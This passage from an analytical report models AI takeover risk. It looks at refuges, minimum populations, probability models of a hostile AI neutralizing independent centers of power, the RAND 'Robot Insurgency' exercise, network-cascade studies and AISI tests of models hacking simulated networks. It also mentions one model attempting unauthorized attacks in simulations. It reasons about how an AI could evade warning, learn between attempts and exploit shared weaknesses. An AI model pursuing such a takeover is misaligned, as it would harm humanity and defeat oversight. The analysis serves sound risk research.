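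A stored model could still help survivors rebuild by answering questions about thousands of technical subjects, translating manuals and tutoring new engineers. It would make written knowledge much easier to use, but it would help less with tacit knowledge, which MacKenzie describes as a major obstacle to putting human skill into machines. Today's models have learned some skills from examples without anyone writing down the rules, particularly in programming. But a model that had learned mainly from documents would probably have missed the Fogbank impurity, just as the people working from the records did.

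The number of copies is a poor measure of how many independent centers they support, because a million copies of one model share any hidden flaw or loyalty. Five models from developers who trained on different data would give people more protection, provided that the developers had not trained them on one another's output. Even then, the copies would only add centers that can use AI but can't make it, so a town whose last server failed would have to rely on its books and what its people remembered.

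## Isolated regions and refuges

Refuges are places where distance, isolation or supplies would let people outlive a global catastrophe. Some communities already live without outside supplies, and others have stores that would last for months or years. A town could still grow food and raise children without any working servers. Refuges matter most if the AI's goal is extermination. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, writes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, in all the varied environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. An AI that wanted only control could ignore most refuges, because very few could resist it or rebuild an industrial society.

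### Five kinds of refuge

| Kind of place | People | Time without outside supply |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontacted peoples | At least 196 groups, from a few people to about 750 each | Indefinite, if outsiders leave their land alone |
| Small remote islands | From fewer than 50 (Pitcairn) to several thousand (Easter Island) | Years or generations where people can farm and fish |
| Antarctic stations | About 1,000 in winter and 5,000 in summer | One to two years |
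| Missile submarines at sea | 100 to 155 per boat, perhaps 2,000 in all | About half a year |
| Stocked bunkers | Unknown, and few have permanent residents | Days or weeks in most public shelters, up to five years in some private ones |

Most of these figures are rough, especially the times. The count of uncontacted peoples comes from *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), a survey by Survival International, which campaigns for their rights. It covers peoples who avoid outsiders and have no permanent relationship with them, though they know outsiders exist. Of the 196 groups, 187 live in the Amazon, including 124 in Brazil. The largest group, the Mashco Piro of Peru, has about 750 members. If every group were that large, the total population would be 147,000, but the true figure is probably far lower.

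Countries count these groups differently. Brazil lists eight groups of uncontacted Yanomami separately, while Peru lists the Mashco Piro once, although they live in several groups. Survival International kept each country's method and notes that counting every group separately would give a higher total. Including cases with weaker evidence would raise the total to as many as 225. The organization estimated 70 in 2000, and the increase since then reflects better evidence.

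Uncontacted peoples feed and house themselves, although most have obtained some metal tools from outside. Their isolation does not hide them, since governments photograph some of them from the air. Twenty-six of the groups live in one area along the border between Brazil and Peru, so they do poorly on the test of separate location. Survival International expects more than 90 groups to disappear within ten years if logging, mining and other current threats continue. An AI that expanded industry with no concern for people would threaten them in much the same way, even if it did not aim to kill them. Governments could not prepare these communities as refuges without contacting them. The communities have refused contact, and it would endanger them, because disease typically kills more than 80% of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon.

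Tristan da Cunha, a British territory in the South Atlantic, has fewer than 250 people and is more than 2,000 kilometers from the nearest inhabited island. By most accounts no ship called there between 1909 and 1919, and about a hundred islanders lived on potatoes, fish and livestock. Islanders today use imported diesel and medicine, so another decade alone would be harder, but many would probably survive it. In 1961 a volcanic eruption forced everyone to leave for Britain, and most returned two years later. The settlement might have ended if the islanders had had no ships to leave on and no country to receive them.

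Several thousand Aboriginal people lived in Tasmania for about 10,000 years without contact with the Australian mainland. Tasmania is a better example of long survival in isolation than Easter Island, which Turchin and Green (2018) cite in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*. They write that Easter Island's community survived in isolation for thousands of years, but archaeologists now usually date its settlement to around 1200, so its isolation lasted for centuries. Turchin and Green think that islands protect against many lesser risks but remain vulnerable to tsunamis and other hazards.

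About 40 Antarctic stations stay open through the winter, most with a few dozen people. Ships and aircraft bring food and fuel in summer, and a station with large reserves could probably last a second winter. After that, the staff would have to leave or try to live on seals and fish without fuel for heating. A nuclear submarine makes its own oxygen and fresh water, so food limits how long it can stay at sea. Hardly any children live at the Antarctic stations, and submarine crews are mostly men. A missile submarine has its weapons, but its crew would need to reach land and join other survivors to found a lasting community.

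Bunkers have room for many more people than are ever inside them. Switzerland has shelter places for roughly its whole population of nine million, but nobody lives in the shelters, so they would help only people who had enough warning to reach them. The owners of a converted missile silo in Kansas advertise room for about 75 people for five years. *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) proposes a stricter standard, surface-independence, which a refuge meets if it can function without anything from the Earth's surface. It covers refuges underground and in space, where it is very difficult to produce food and dispose of waste. A bunker that relies on stored food does not meet this standard, because its occupants must eventually come out.

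### Which islands do best?

Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, ranked 20 island states by how well they might preserve humanity through a disease outbreak, using measures in nine areas that covered population, location, resources and society. The best candidates were New Zealand, Australia and Iceland, according to the researchers' announcement on the website Global & Disaster Medicine. They were looking for places that could rebuild a technological society, and they left out states with fewer than 250,000 people. Global Voices' *Is the Caribbean apocalypse-proof?* (2020) reports Wilson's view that smaller islands might well survive without help.

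A follow-up study used 14 factors, including education, military capability and health security. Newswise lists its top five as Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Japan and Cuba. The researchers also found that in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, islands tended to do better if they had fewer visitors and were farther from the nearest landmass. But Western Australia and China also kept the disease rare for most of the first two years, so a refuge from a pandemic does not have to be an island.

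In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*, Boyd and Wilson (2022) examined a different danger, nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. They took estimates of each country's food production per person and subtracted the crop losses that an earlier modeling study predicted for 5, 27 and 150 million tonnes of soot. To pass, a country had to produce at least 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, roughly enough for people to keep their weight.

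Five of the 38 island nations in the data passed in the worst case: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. Indonesia, Mauritius and the Philippines also passed in the mildest case. The researchers then compared these eight nations on 13 factors, including food, energy, manufacturing, political stability and military spending.

| Measure | Australia | New Zealand | Iceland | Indonesia |
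|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food in the worst case, kilocalories per person per day | 9,483 | 4,000 | 3,486 | 1,854 |
| Energy produced, as a share of energy used | 320% | 76% | 88% | 184% |
| Manufacturing exports (China = 1) | 0.042 | 0.0079 | 0.00057 | 0.052 |
| Military spending | $27.5 billion | $3.0 billion | None | $9.4 billion |
| Average rank among the eight nations | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

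These figures come from a preprint. The published version revised some of them but reached the same main conclusions. Australia could feed another 85 million people even in the worst case, although climate scientists disagree about whether a war could put as much soot into the upper atmosphere as that case assumes. The averages weight all 13 factors equally, which favors Iceland, a country with the best scores for social cohesion but almost no manufacturing and no army.

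A highly ranked country might still be unable to manage alone. Boyd and Wilson studied New Zealand more closely and found that its dependence on imports was a bigger problem than food. Its farms, trucks and power grid rely on imported fuel and parts, and running out of them could cause one failure after another. In their view, the country could end up with eighteenth-century agriculture and no digital technology. They disagree with the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that New Zealand would probably keep most of its technology and institutions. They also cite a 1980s study which found that a nuclear war could fundamentally disrupt New Zealand even if no bomb landed there and the climate did not change. An AI takeover that stopped world trade could do the same.

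New Zealand has since become more dependent on imported fuel because it closed its only oil refinery in 2022. Australia's energy figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because it reflects large exports of coal and gas, while the country imports most of its refined liquid fuel. Australia could probably make more fuel itself if it had years to adapt, but its farms and trucks would need fuel long before then.

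King and Jones (2021), in *An Analysis of the Potential for the Formation of ‘Nodes of Persisting Complexity’*, looked for countries that might keep a complex society running while the rest of the world became poorer, less connected and less organized. They began with the 20 highest-ranked countries in an index of vulnerability to climate change and readiness to adapt. They then scored each country from one to five on three further measures: farmland per person, isolation from large populations, and domestic energy and manufacturing. The five countries that scored more than 10 out of 15 were New Zealand, Australia, Iceland, Britain and Ireland. After examining each of these more closely, they judged that New Zealand had the most potential and were less confident about Britain.

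King and Jones describe their method as simple and superficial. It also left out every country outside the top 20 of the original index, however isolated or well fed. New Zealand's first place depends on the generous assumptions that domestic factories could keep electricity grids at least partly working and that farms could replace imported fertilizer and machinery or do without them. King and Jones also set aside large-scale road transport and aviation. Boyd and Wilson expect New Zealand to fail in these areas, so King and Jones give little evidence against a collapse in New Zealand.

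The rankings also depend on the type of disaster. Britain and Ireland do well in a study concerned mainly with climate change and failing trade, but neither is among the five island nations that could feed themselves in the worst nuclear winter. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland did well in all of the studies, though the studies share some authors and measures. None considers an opponent that could search for survivors or influence an island's government through the internet. Software can cross an ocean that would slow the spread of disease, and a remote island that relied on a foreign AI to run its hospitals and power stations would do badly on the test of separate information and software.

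### How few people could restore the species?

Published estimates of the smallest group that could restore the species run from about 100 people to about 40,000. Much of this work concerns space travel, which raises the similar problem of how small a group can survive without newcomers.

In 2018 Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi published one of the lowest estimates. They simulated a 6,300-year space voyage and found that a starting crew of 98 could survive it. Their model included rules to control the size of the crew and prevent close relatives from having children together. In 2020 Jean-Marc Salotti calculated that 110 people could sustain a settlement on Mars. He based his estimate on the hours of work needed to keep the settlers alive and did not require genetic diversity.

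In 2014 the anthropologist Cameron Smith estimated a much higher range, from 14,000 to 44,000 people, and recommended 40,000. The voyage he considered would last only about 150 years, but he wanted a population large enough to survive disasters along the way and arrive healthy and genetically diverse.

Conservation biologists have long used a rule of thumb that 50 breeding individuals can avoid severe inbreeding for a few generations, while 500 can keep enough genetic variety to adapt over the long term. In 2014 Richard Frankham and two colleagues proposed doubling both numbers. These figures describe an idealized population in which everyone has an equal chance of leaving descendants. Real populations include children and old people, and some adults have many more children than others, so they usually need several times as many members. A 2007 review by Lochran Traill and colleagues covered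 212 species and found that the median species needed about 4,200 individuals.

The estimates differ mainly because they are based on different goals. A hundred people might avoid extinction if they were young, healthy and lucky, and if they chose partners carefully. A population needs thousands of people to withstand epidemics, famines and accidents for many generations without such planning. The largest estimates are for preserving much of humanity's genetic variety, which would benefit later generations but may not be necessary for survival.

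Some very small groups have survived in isolation. Mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* and the Polynesians with them, fewer than 30 people in all, settled Pitcairn in 1790. Violence killed most of the men within a few years, but the population had grown to nearly 200 by 1856. The larger Norse settlements in Greenland, with perhaps 2,000 people at their peak, lasted more than four centuries but disappeared in the fifteenth century. Successful founders are easier to study because they leave descendants, so cases like Pitcairn may make small groups look safer than they are.

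If 100 people are enough to restore the species, Tristan da Cunha and some of the larger uncontacted groups could each do it alone. If the minimum is about 4,000, none of the known uncontacted groups is large enough, but Easter Island, with about 8,000 people, might be. The Solomon Islands and Vanuatu have several hundred thousand people each, which exceeds every estimate of the minimum. Adding up the populations of small refuges would be misleading unless their people could meet. Without ships or radios, each of twenty groups of 200 would be at risk of dying out, even though they total 4,000 people.

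### Which refuges are centers of power

Australia and New Zealand are the clearest cases of refuges that are also centers of power. Both have a government, armed forces and universities, and both produce more food than their people need. But they could not defeat an AI that controlled a major industrial economy. Australia accounts for little more than 1% of the world's military spending, and neither country makes advanced chips. Early in a conflict, they could warn other governments, refuse to hand control to an AI and keep it out of their own institutions. Later, they would matter mainly for rebuilding, which would depend on replacing imported fuel and parts before their existing equipment failed.

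These countries are already among the 170 or so with armed forces, so counting them again as refuges would not add centers able to resist. Counting parts of a country separately might add a few centers able to rebuild, if those parts could manage alone. Boyd and Wilson ask whether planners should focus on large islands within countries, such as Tasmania, Japan's Hokkaido and New Zealand's South Island. Tasmania has about 575,000 people, an elected state government, a university, productive farms and its own hydroelectric power. It has no army of its own, but it could perhaps rebuild if the Australian mainland could not.

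Iceland counts as a weak center for rebuilding. It has a working government, universities and plentiful electricity, but fewer than 400,000 people would have to fill every specialized job. It has no army, so it could contribute little to armed resistance.

The Solomon Islands and Vanuatu matter mainly as obstacles to extermination. They have enough food and people to continue the species, and both have governments and schools. But they have little industry and few engineers, and would need generations to match Australia in either. They would become centers of power only if an AI left them alone for that long.

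Tristan da Cunha and the uncontacted peoples count as centers only if the AI is trying to exterminate humanity, and only if their populations are large enough to sustain themselves. Like armed towns that an AI had left alone, they would have no say over humanity's future. Polar crews, submariners and people in bunkers are in an even weaker position, because they would need to find food and other survivors before their supplies ran out.

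## How redundancy changes the odds

An AI that wanted lasting control would have to overcome nuclear-armed states, other militaries and the few remote countries able to rebuild. A simple probability model shows how much their number, strength and independence lower the AI's chance of success. The inputs here are illustrative because nobody has measured the real values.

### When every center must fall

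Suppose there are n independent centers and an AI has the same probability, p, of neutralizing each one. If any single survivor could undo its control, the AI has to neutralize them all. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so its overall chance is

pⁿ

With nine centers and p = 0.9, an AI that would beat any one center nine times out of ten has only a 39% chance of beating all nine, so it is more likely to fail than to succeed. Nine centers give poor protection against an extremely capable AI, because its chance of beating them all rises to 91% if p is 0.99.

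To have a 90% chance of neutralizing all nine centers, the AI needs a probability of success, p, of about 98.8% against each one, which is the ninth root of 0.9. Its maximum failure rate is therefore about 1.2% per center, and doubling the number of centers would roughly halve that rate.

| Independent centers | AI's chance if p = 0.9 | AI's chance if p = 0.99 | p needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
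| 1 | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| 9 | 39% | 91% | 98.8% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 67% | 99.7% |
| 170 | Almost zero | 18% | 99.94% |

The 170 in the last row is roughly the number of countries with armed forces. If all 170 militaries were independent and any one of them could reverse a takeover, even an AI with a 99% chance of neutralizing each would probably fail. Neither condition holds for real militaries, since many share suppliers and most could not defeat a major power alone.

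### When one survivor is not enough

If humans need at least three of nine centers to resist, the AI can leave two of them alone and still win. It has to neutralize only seven. The chance of neutralizing exactly k centers out of nine is

C(9, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k centers from nine. With p = 0.9, the AI has a 17% chance of neutralizing exactly seven, a 39% chance of exactly eight and a 39% chance of all nine. Its total chance of success is about 95%, compared with 39% when one survivor was enough. If humans needed two survivors, the figure would be 77%.

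One large, self-sufficient country might manage to rebuild alone, so the 39% figure is the better guide to rebuilding. Defeating an AI that already controlled a major economy would probably take several countries acting together, and the 95% figure is the better guide to that.

### Adding a common cause

Both calculations assume independence. To relax that assumption, let c be the probability that one event or weakness disables every center at once. If this doesn't happen, the AI has to deal with them one by one as before. Its chance of success is then

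c + (1 − c)pⁿ

With c = 0.3 and p = 0.9, the AI's chance against nine centers is 57%. Against forty it is 31%, and adding more centers cannot bring it below 30%.

| Centers (p = 0.9) | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 39% | 45% | 57% |
| 20 | 12% | 21% | 39% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 11% | 31% |
| 170 | Almost zero | 10% | 30% |

Beyond some number of centers, making them more independent therefore protects people more than adding another. With nine centers and c at 30%, a tenth center would lower the AI's chance of success by 2.7 percentage points, while reducing c to 29% would lower it by 0.6. With forty centers, adding one would lower it by 0.1 points, while the same reduction in c would lower it by 1 point. The two effects are about equal at twenty centers. That crossover depends on the chosen inputs and on how hard it is to add a center or remove a shared weakness.

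People would benefit from making even some of the centers independent. If ten of the forty did not share the common weakness, the AI would still have to neutralize those ten one by one after the other thirty had failed. Its overall chance of success would fall from 31% to about 11%. Adding 130 centers that shared the weakness would only lower it from 31% to 30%.

Uncertainty about the AI's ability has a similar effect, even when no physical link connects the centers. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be very strong, with p = 0.99, or much weaker, with p = 0.5. A strong AI would be strong against all nine centers, so the correct method is to calculate the chance of neutralizing all nine in each case and then average the two results, which gives 46%. Averaging p first gives 0.745 per center and only a 7% chance against all nine. With forty centers, the correct figure is still 33%. Anyone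 who estimates p from one center and then multiplies will therefore overstate the protection that a large number of centers provides.

### Unequal centers, learning and warning

Real centers are not equally hard to neutralize. If the AI has a 99% chance against each of eight centers and a 50% chance against the ninth, its overall chance is 46%. That chance could never exceed 50%, however easy the other eight were. It would take 69 of the easy centers to lower the AI's chance as much as one hard center does. A government that can run its own defenses, power and AI may therefore lower that chance more than dozens of governments that rely on somebody else's. The effective number would not reflect this if the hardest center were small.

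An AI that took on centers one after another could also learn from each attempt. Suppose its first attempt has a 20% chance of failure and each success halves the chance of failure on the next. It would then have a 65% chance of neutralizing nine centers, compared with 13% if it learned nothing. With forty centers its chance would still be 65%, because almost all the risk would be in the first few attempts.

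Warning, by contrast, lowers the AI's odds. If the AI took the first three centers by surprise, with p = 0.99, and the remaining six were on guard, with p = 0.8, its chance against all nine would be 25% instead of 91%. It could avoid giving warning by acting against every center at once, but then it would have no earlier attempts to learn from. It could also learn in ways that gave no warning, for example through simulations or years of ordinary work for the governments concerned. How far warning helps therefore depends largely on whether people recognize an early attempt as hostile.

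### Survivors who do nothing

The formulas count every surviving center as one that acts. A government might instead misunderstand what has happened, wait for better evidence or decide that resistance is hopeless. If a is the probability that a survivor acts effectively, each center stops the AI with probability a(1 − p), and the AI's chance of success becomes

(1 − a(1 − p))ⁿ

If a hostile AI has a 90% chance of neutralizing each of nine independent centers, its chance of success is 39% if every surviving center acts against it, 63% if half do and 83% if only a fifth do.

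The best available evidence on this point comes from "Robot Insurgency", an exercise RAND published in October 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, beginning that spring, with 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. In each two-hour session, the players acted as senior members of the National Security Council advising the president.

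The scenario began with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country, with similar attacks reported around the world. The players did not know who was responsible, and in all four runs they debated whether it was China. Their preferred response depended on the answer.

If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would quickly need China's help to lock down networks. They thought these options were mutually exclusive, because a country can hardly mobilize against China while asking it for close cooperation.

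In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories. Players in every run wanted to counterattack but were unsure how, and their suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data center to using the electromagnetic-pulse weapons that Vermeer examined. They also doubted that the government could shut down the right machines. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would need to coordinate a response. Smith and colleagues report that many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had spread so widely.

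The exercise is limited evidence. In the first half, RAND deliberately gave the players no information about the attacker, so their failure to identify it can't be used to estimate how often real intelligence agencies would fail. All the players were also advising a single government. Still, the four groups had different members and reached the same impasse, so one group's habits are unlikely to explain it.

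A survivor who acts on a mistaken belief could also do more harm than one who does nothing. For example, a submarine captain might retaliate against the wrong country. The players had a related worry that hostile states would take advantage of the crisis, and they asked for ways to deter them.

They also identified measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure, isolating suspect data centers and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Players in all four runs wanted a private channel to China, set up in advance, for discussing a rogue AI. In the model, such measures might raise a in both countries and would probably cost much less than creating a new center of power.

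### Hubs and linked networks

Trade, electricity and communications connect centers, as governments do, so losing one center can isolate or disable others. Network scientists represent such networks as nodes joined by links, then remove nodes and measure what remains connected.

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the homogeneous network, every node had about the same number of links. In the other, called scale-free, most nodes had very few links and a few hubs had a great many. The researchers removed nodes either at random, to represent accidents, or in order, starting with the most connected, to represent a deliberate attack.

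Randomly removing 5% of the scale-free network's nodes did not change the average shortest path between the rest. Removing the best-connected 5% doubled that distance, and removing the best-connected 18% or so broke the network into many separate pieces. On a map of 6,209 of the networks that made up the internet at the time, randomly removing 2.5% also had no effect, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled the average distance. The mapped network broke apart when about 3% were removed in that order.

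These results show why estimates of p should not rely on past accidents. An AI would choose its targets, so a system that has survived decades of random faults might still be fragile. But a small percentage can be a large number of targets. Three percent of that map is nearly 190 separate networks, and today's internet is much larger.

Researchers disagree about how many real networks have the scale-free form. *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) tested nearly 1,000 datasets from biology, technology and society, and found the strongest evidence for it in only 4% and the weakest in 52%. *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues, 2018) replied that real data are never perfectly regular and that such networks are not nearly so rare under a more realistic definition. Redundancy depends less on the exact mathematical form than on whether a few members have far more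 connections than the others. As earlier sections showed, arms exports, chipmaking machines and AI computing power depend heavily on a few suppliers.

More recently, *Simultaneous Degradation of Percolation and Cascade Robustness Under Targeted Hub Removal* (2026) removed hubs from five real networks and simulated how later failures would spread. In all five, failures spread widely under conditions in which the intact network would have contained them. The paper's rule predicts this weakness in the World Wide Web but not in power grids, whose links are spread much more evenly among their nodes.

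The danger is greater when two networks depend on each other. For example, power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modeled two networks in which each node relied on a partner in the other. If a node fails, its partner fails too. This can cut off other nodes from the main body of the second network, and their partners in the first network then fail. The cascade continues until the remaining nodes form a stable core or none are left.

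A single homogeneous network keeps a large connected core as long as its nodes average more than one link each. A pair that depend on each other need about 2.45. If the nodes start with four links on average, the single network can lose up to 75% of them at random before it falls apart, while the pair collapses after losing about 39%. (Albert and colleagues put the limit for a homogeneous network with four links per node at 28% and found no real difference between accidents and attacks. Their figure is too low for accidents, so that part of their result is doubtful.)

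In the paired model, hubs also no longer help networks withstand accidents, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail when that node does. Two systems that each have an excellent safety record could therefore be unsafe when they depend on each other.

The collapse is also sudden, according to *Multilayer network science* (2025), a review that describes a laboratory demonstration in coupled superconducting materials. A single network usually deteriorates gradually, which gives people time to react. Another review, *Multilayer Network Science* (2024), reports that the collapse becomes gradual if few enough nodes depend on the other network. This is the network studies' strongest support for the role of c in the model, because cutting dependence changes how the system fails without adding nodes.

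None of these studies gives a number for c. Superconductors do not repair themselves or keep stockpiles, and most network models assume that a node fails as soon as it is disconnected from the main network. That assumption is reasonable for a power station, but not for a farming region that feeds itself or for a refuge, which may be safer when cut off.

### Tenochtitlan and the Maya kingdoms

The Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and the Maya are a rough comparison between fighting a concentrated opponent and a scattered one. The Spanish defeated the Aztecs, the example in *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, in about two years, but took far longer to conquer the neighboring Maya.

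Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. He took the Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, and Moctezuma's influence crumbled, according to a history textbook published by Macmillan. Cortés also exploited divisions within the empire and allied with the city of Tlaxcala. By the final assault he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous allies. Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521.

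The Maya had many kingdoms and no common ruler to capture. Spanish forces invaded Yucatán in 1527, left in 1535, returned in 1540 and then faced a large rebellion in 1546–47. Farther south, in the forests of Petén, the Itza kingdom remained independent until 1697, when Spanish troops took its island capital, Nojpetén, 176 years after the fall of Tenochtitlan.

The two cases seem consistent with the model, since the single center fell quickly and the many centers had to fall separately. But the cases also differ in many other ways, and historians have other explanations for the delay.

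Terrain can affect how long an independent center of power holds out. *The Nearly Impossible Conquest of the Guatemalan Lowlands* argues that the Spanish were unprepared for the landscape of central Petén, which the Maya knew well. This helps to explain why the Itza held out much longer than other Maya. The K'iche' kingdom in the Guatemalan highlands was just as separate from its neighbors, but it fell in 1524.

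The Spanish also had less reason to persist. Meznar (2022) explains in *Maya Resist Spanish Incursions in Yucatán* that Yucatán had little gold, and that news of treasure in Peru drew soldiers away in the 1530s. Those who came back in 1540 expected forced labor and tribute instead. Part of the delay therefore reflects Spanish priorities rather than Maya strength. If an AI left poor or remote regions until last, that delay could also partly reflect its priorities.

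Disease killed enormous numbers of people in both places, perhaps 90% of the Maya within a century of contact, so it cannot easily explain why the Maya resisted for so much longer. It does help explain why they eventually lost, because the kingdoms were all vulnerable to smallpox even though they had separate rulers and armies. Meznar writes that disease, drought and famine continued to weaken Yucatán's communities after the Spanish left, and that old rivalries then turned into civil wars.

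Political separation did not always help the Maya either. The Xiu of Mani sided with the Spanish against their rivals, the Cocom of Sotuta, just as Tlaxcala had sided with Cortés. A center that joins the attacker removes one obstacle and makes the remaining ones easier to overcome, and the model does not account for this.

Evidence from other countries also complicates the idea that centralized societies are easier to conquer. *Who was colonized and when?* (Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman, 2016) found that non-European societies with a longer history of statehood and more advanced technology in 1500 were less likely to become European colonies, and those that did were colonized later. Distance from Europe, disease and latitude also mattered, though less consistently. *Land productivity and colonization*, which covers 136 present-day countries between 1462 and 1922, found that naturally productive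 land favored colonization. An old state is not necessarily centralized, so these findings do not refute the comparison between the Aztecs and the Maya, but they suggest that the strength of each center mattered at least as much as the number of centers.

The case that warning helps is somewhat better. Gonzalo Guerrero, a Spaniard shipwrecked in 1511, joined the Maya and taught them how to resist European methods of war. Meznar considers his help an important resource that the Aztecs lacked. The Maya also dug covered pits on forest trails to trap horses and their riders. Having time to study the invaders made the Maya harder to defeat, although they may have been lucky to have such a well-informed adviser.

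Spain could also survive its failures, because a defeat in Yucatán did not threaten Madrid and another expedition could follow years later. Repeated attempts greatly weaken the protection that comes from having many centers. An attacker with a 50% chance of success per attempt (p = 0.5) has only a 0.2% chance of defeating all nine centers if it gets one attempt at each. With up to four attempts at each, its chance rises to 94% against a single center and 56% against all nine. A hostile AI would be in Spain's position only if people failed to notice its defeats or could no longer shut it down after one.

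## What could make separate centers fail together

Adding centers does not protect against a weakness that disables all of them at once. Governments, armies and companies in different countries rely on shared software, AI models, electricity and trade, and several of these have already failed. These failures give some idea of how far trouble spreads, who escapes it and how long recovery takes.

### The CrowdStrike failure

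On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed its customers' Windows computers and kept them from restarting properly. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was much wider than that percentage suggests because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services and include nearly 60% of the 500 largest American companies. Airlines canceled 5,078 flights that day, 4.6% of those scheduled. Banks, broadcasters and emergency services in many countries also had trouble.

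Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned the internet-facing services of 2,232 American hospitals every few hours and found disruptions at 759 of them, or 34%. Some of the failed services displayed patients' records and medical images or monitored fetuses. Most recovered within six hours, but 7.8% were out for more than two days. The scans could not detect what was happening inside a hospital, where some staff may have had working alternatives.

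CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but recovery took much longer because somebody had to repair each crashed computer by hand. Delta Air Lines did not return to normal until July 25. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), about 99% of the affected type of software was online again by July 29, ten days after the update.

The CrowdStrike failure is strong evidence that one supplier can disable parts of many centers on the same day. No government lost control of its territory or armed forces, so it is only weak evidence that a supplier could neutralize any of them. But the crash was an accident, and within hours CrowdStrike was trying to help its customers recover, which a hostile AI would not do.

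An attacker can also be inside many organizations at once without causing any visible failure. In 2024 it emerged that Chinese hackers had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies and that the campaign had reached dozens of other countries. The hackers were collecting information, so customers' phones kept working.

### AI that can break into networks

Breaking into many well-defended networks used to require many skilled people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has evidence that this is changing. It builds simulated company networks and measures whether a model can take them over without human help. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps in the earliest network in the table.

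| Simulated network | Defenses | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to solve it, in April. A newer version solved it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Weak | The newer Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | Strong, but with nobody on guard | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

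AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a hardened test network. Its designers did not plant a way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), so the models had to find their own. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

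Other features of the test made it easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

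Even with those limits, the results weaken one reason to expect centers to fail separately. Countries that use different software are safer partly because an attacker has to find a different way into each. If an AI can find new ways in for a few hundred dollars, two governments with no software in common could lose control of their networks in the same week because neither could keep up with the attacker.

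An attack on a supplier could spread to its customers much as CrowdStrike's update did. AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

Defenders can use the same skills to find and repair flaws. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks, and AISI has since measured smaller gaps. A small state might therefore have a capable defensive AI within a year of the leaders, although a hostile AI that was one of the most advanced models would have those months to act. AISI also cautions that open-weight models might take longer to match the latest jumps in ability.

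The strongest evidence here concerns simulated company networks, while evidence about governments is more limited. Separate AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to the Jakarta Post, but all three kept functioning.

### One model in many governments

In mid-2025 the US Department of Defense gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The same year, Britain signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using AI in public services. NATO bought a version of Maven, the command software that Palantir supplies to the American military. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes British work to use the most advanced models for cyber defense across government.

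These arrangements mostly link the United States and its allies, which already share weapons suppliers. China's government and armed forces mainly use Chinese models, and France's armed forces have an agreement with Mistral, a French company. It is harder to tell how much any of these governments depends on AI. An office that uses a model to draft letters could manage without it, but a headquarters that used one to decide which reports to believe could be badly misled before anyone noticed a fault.

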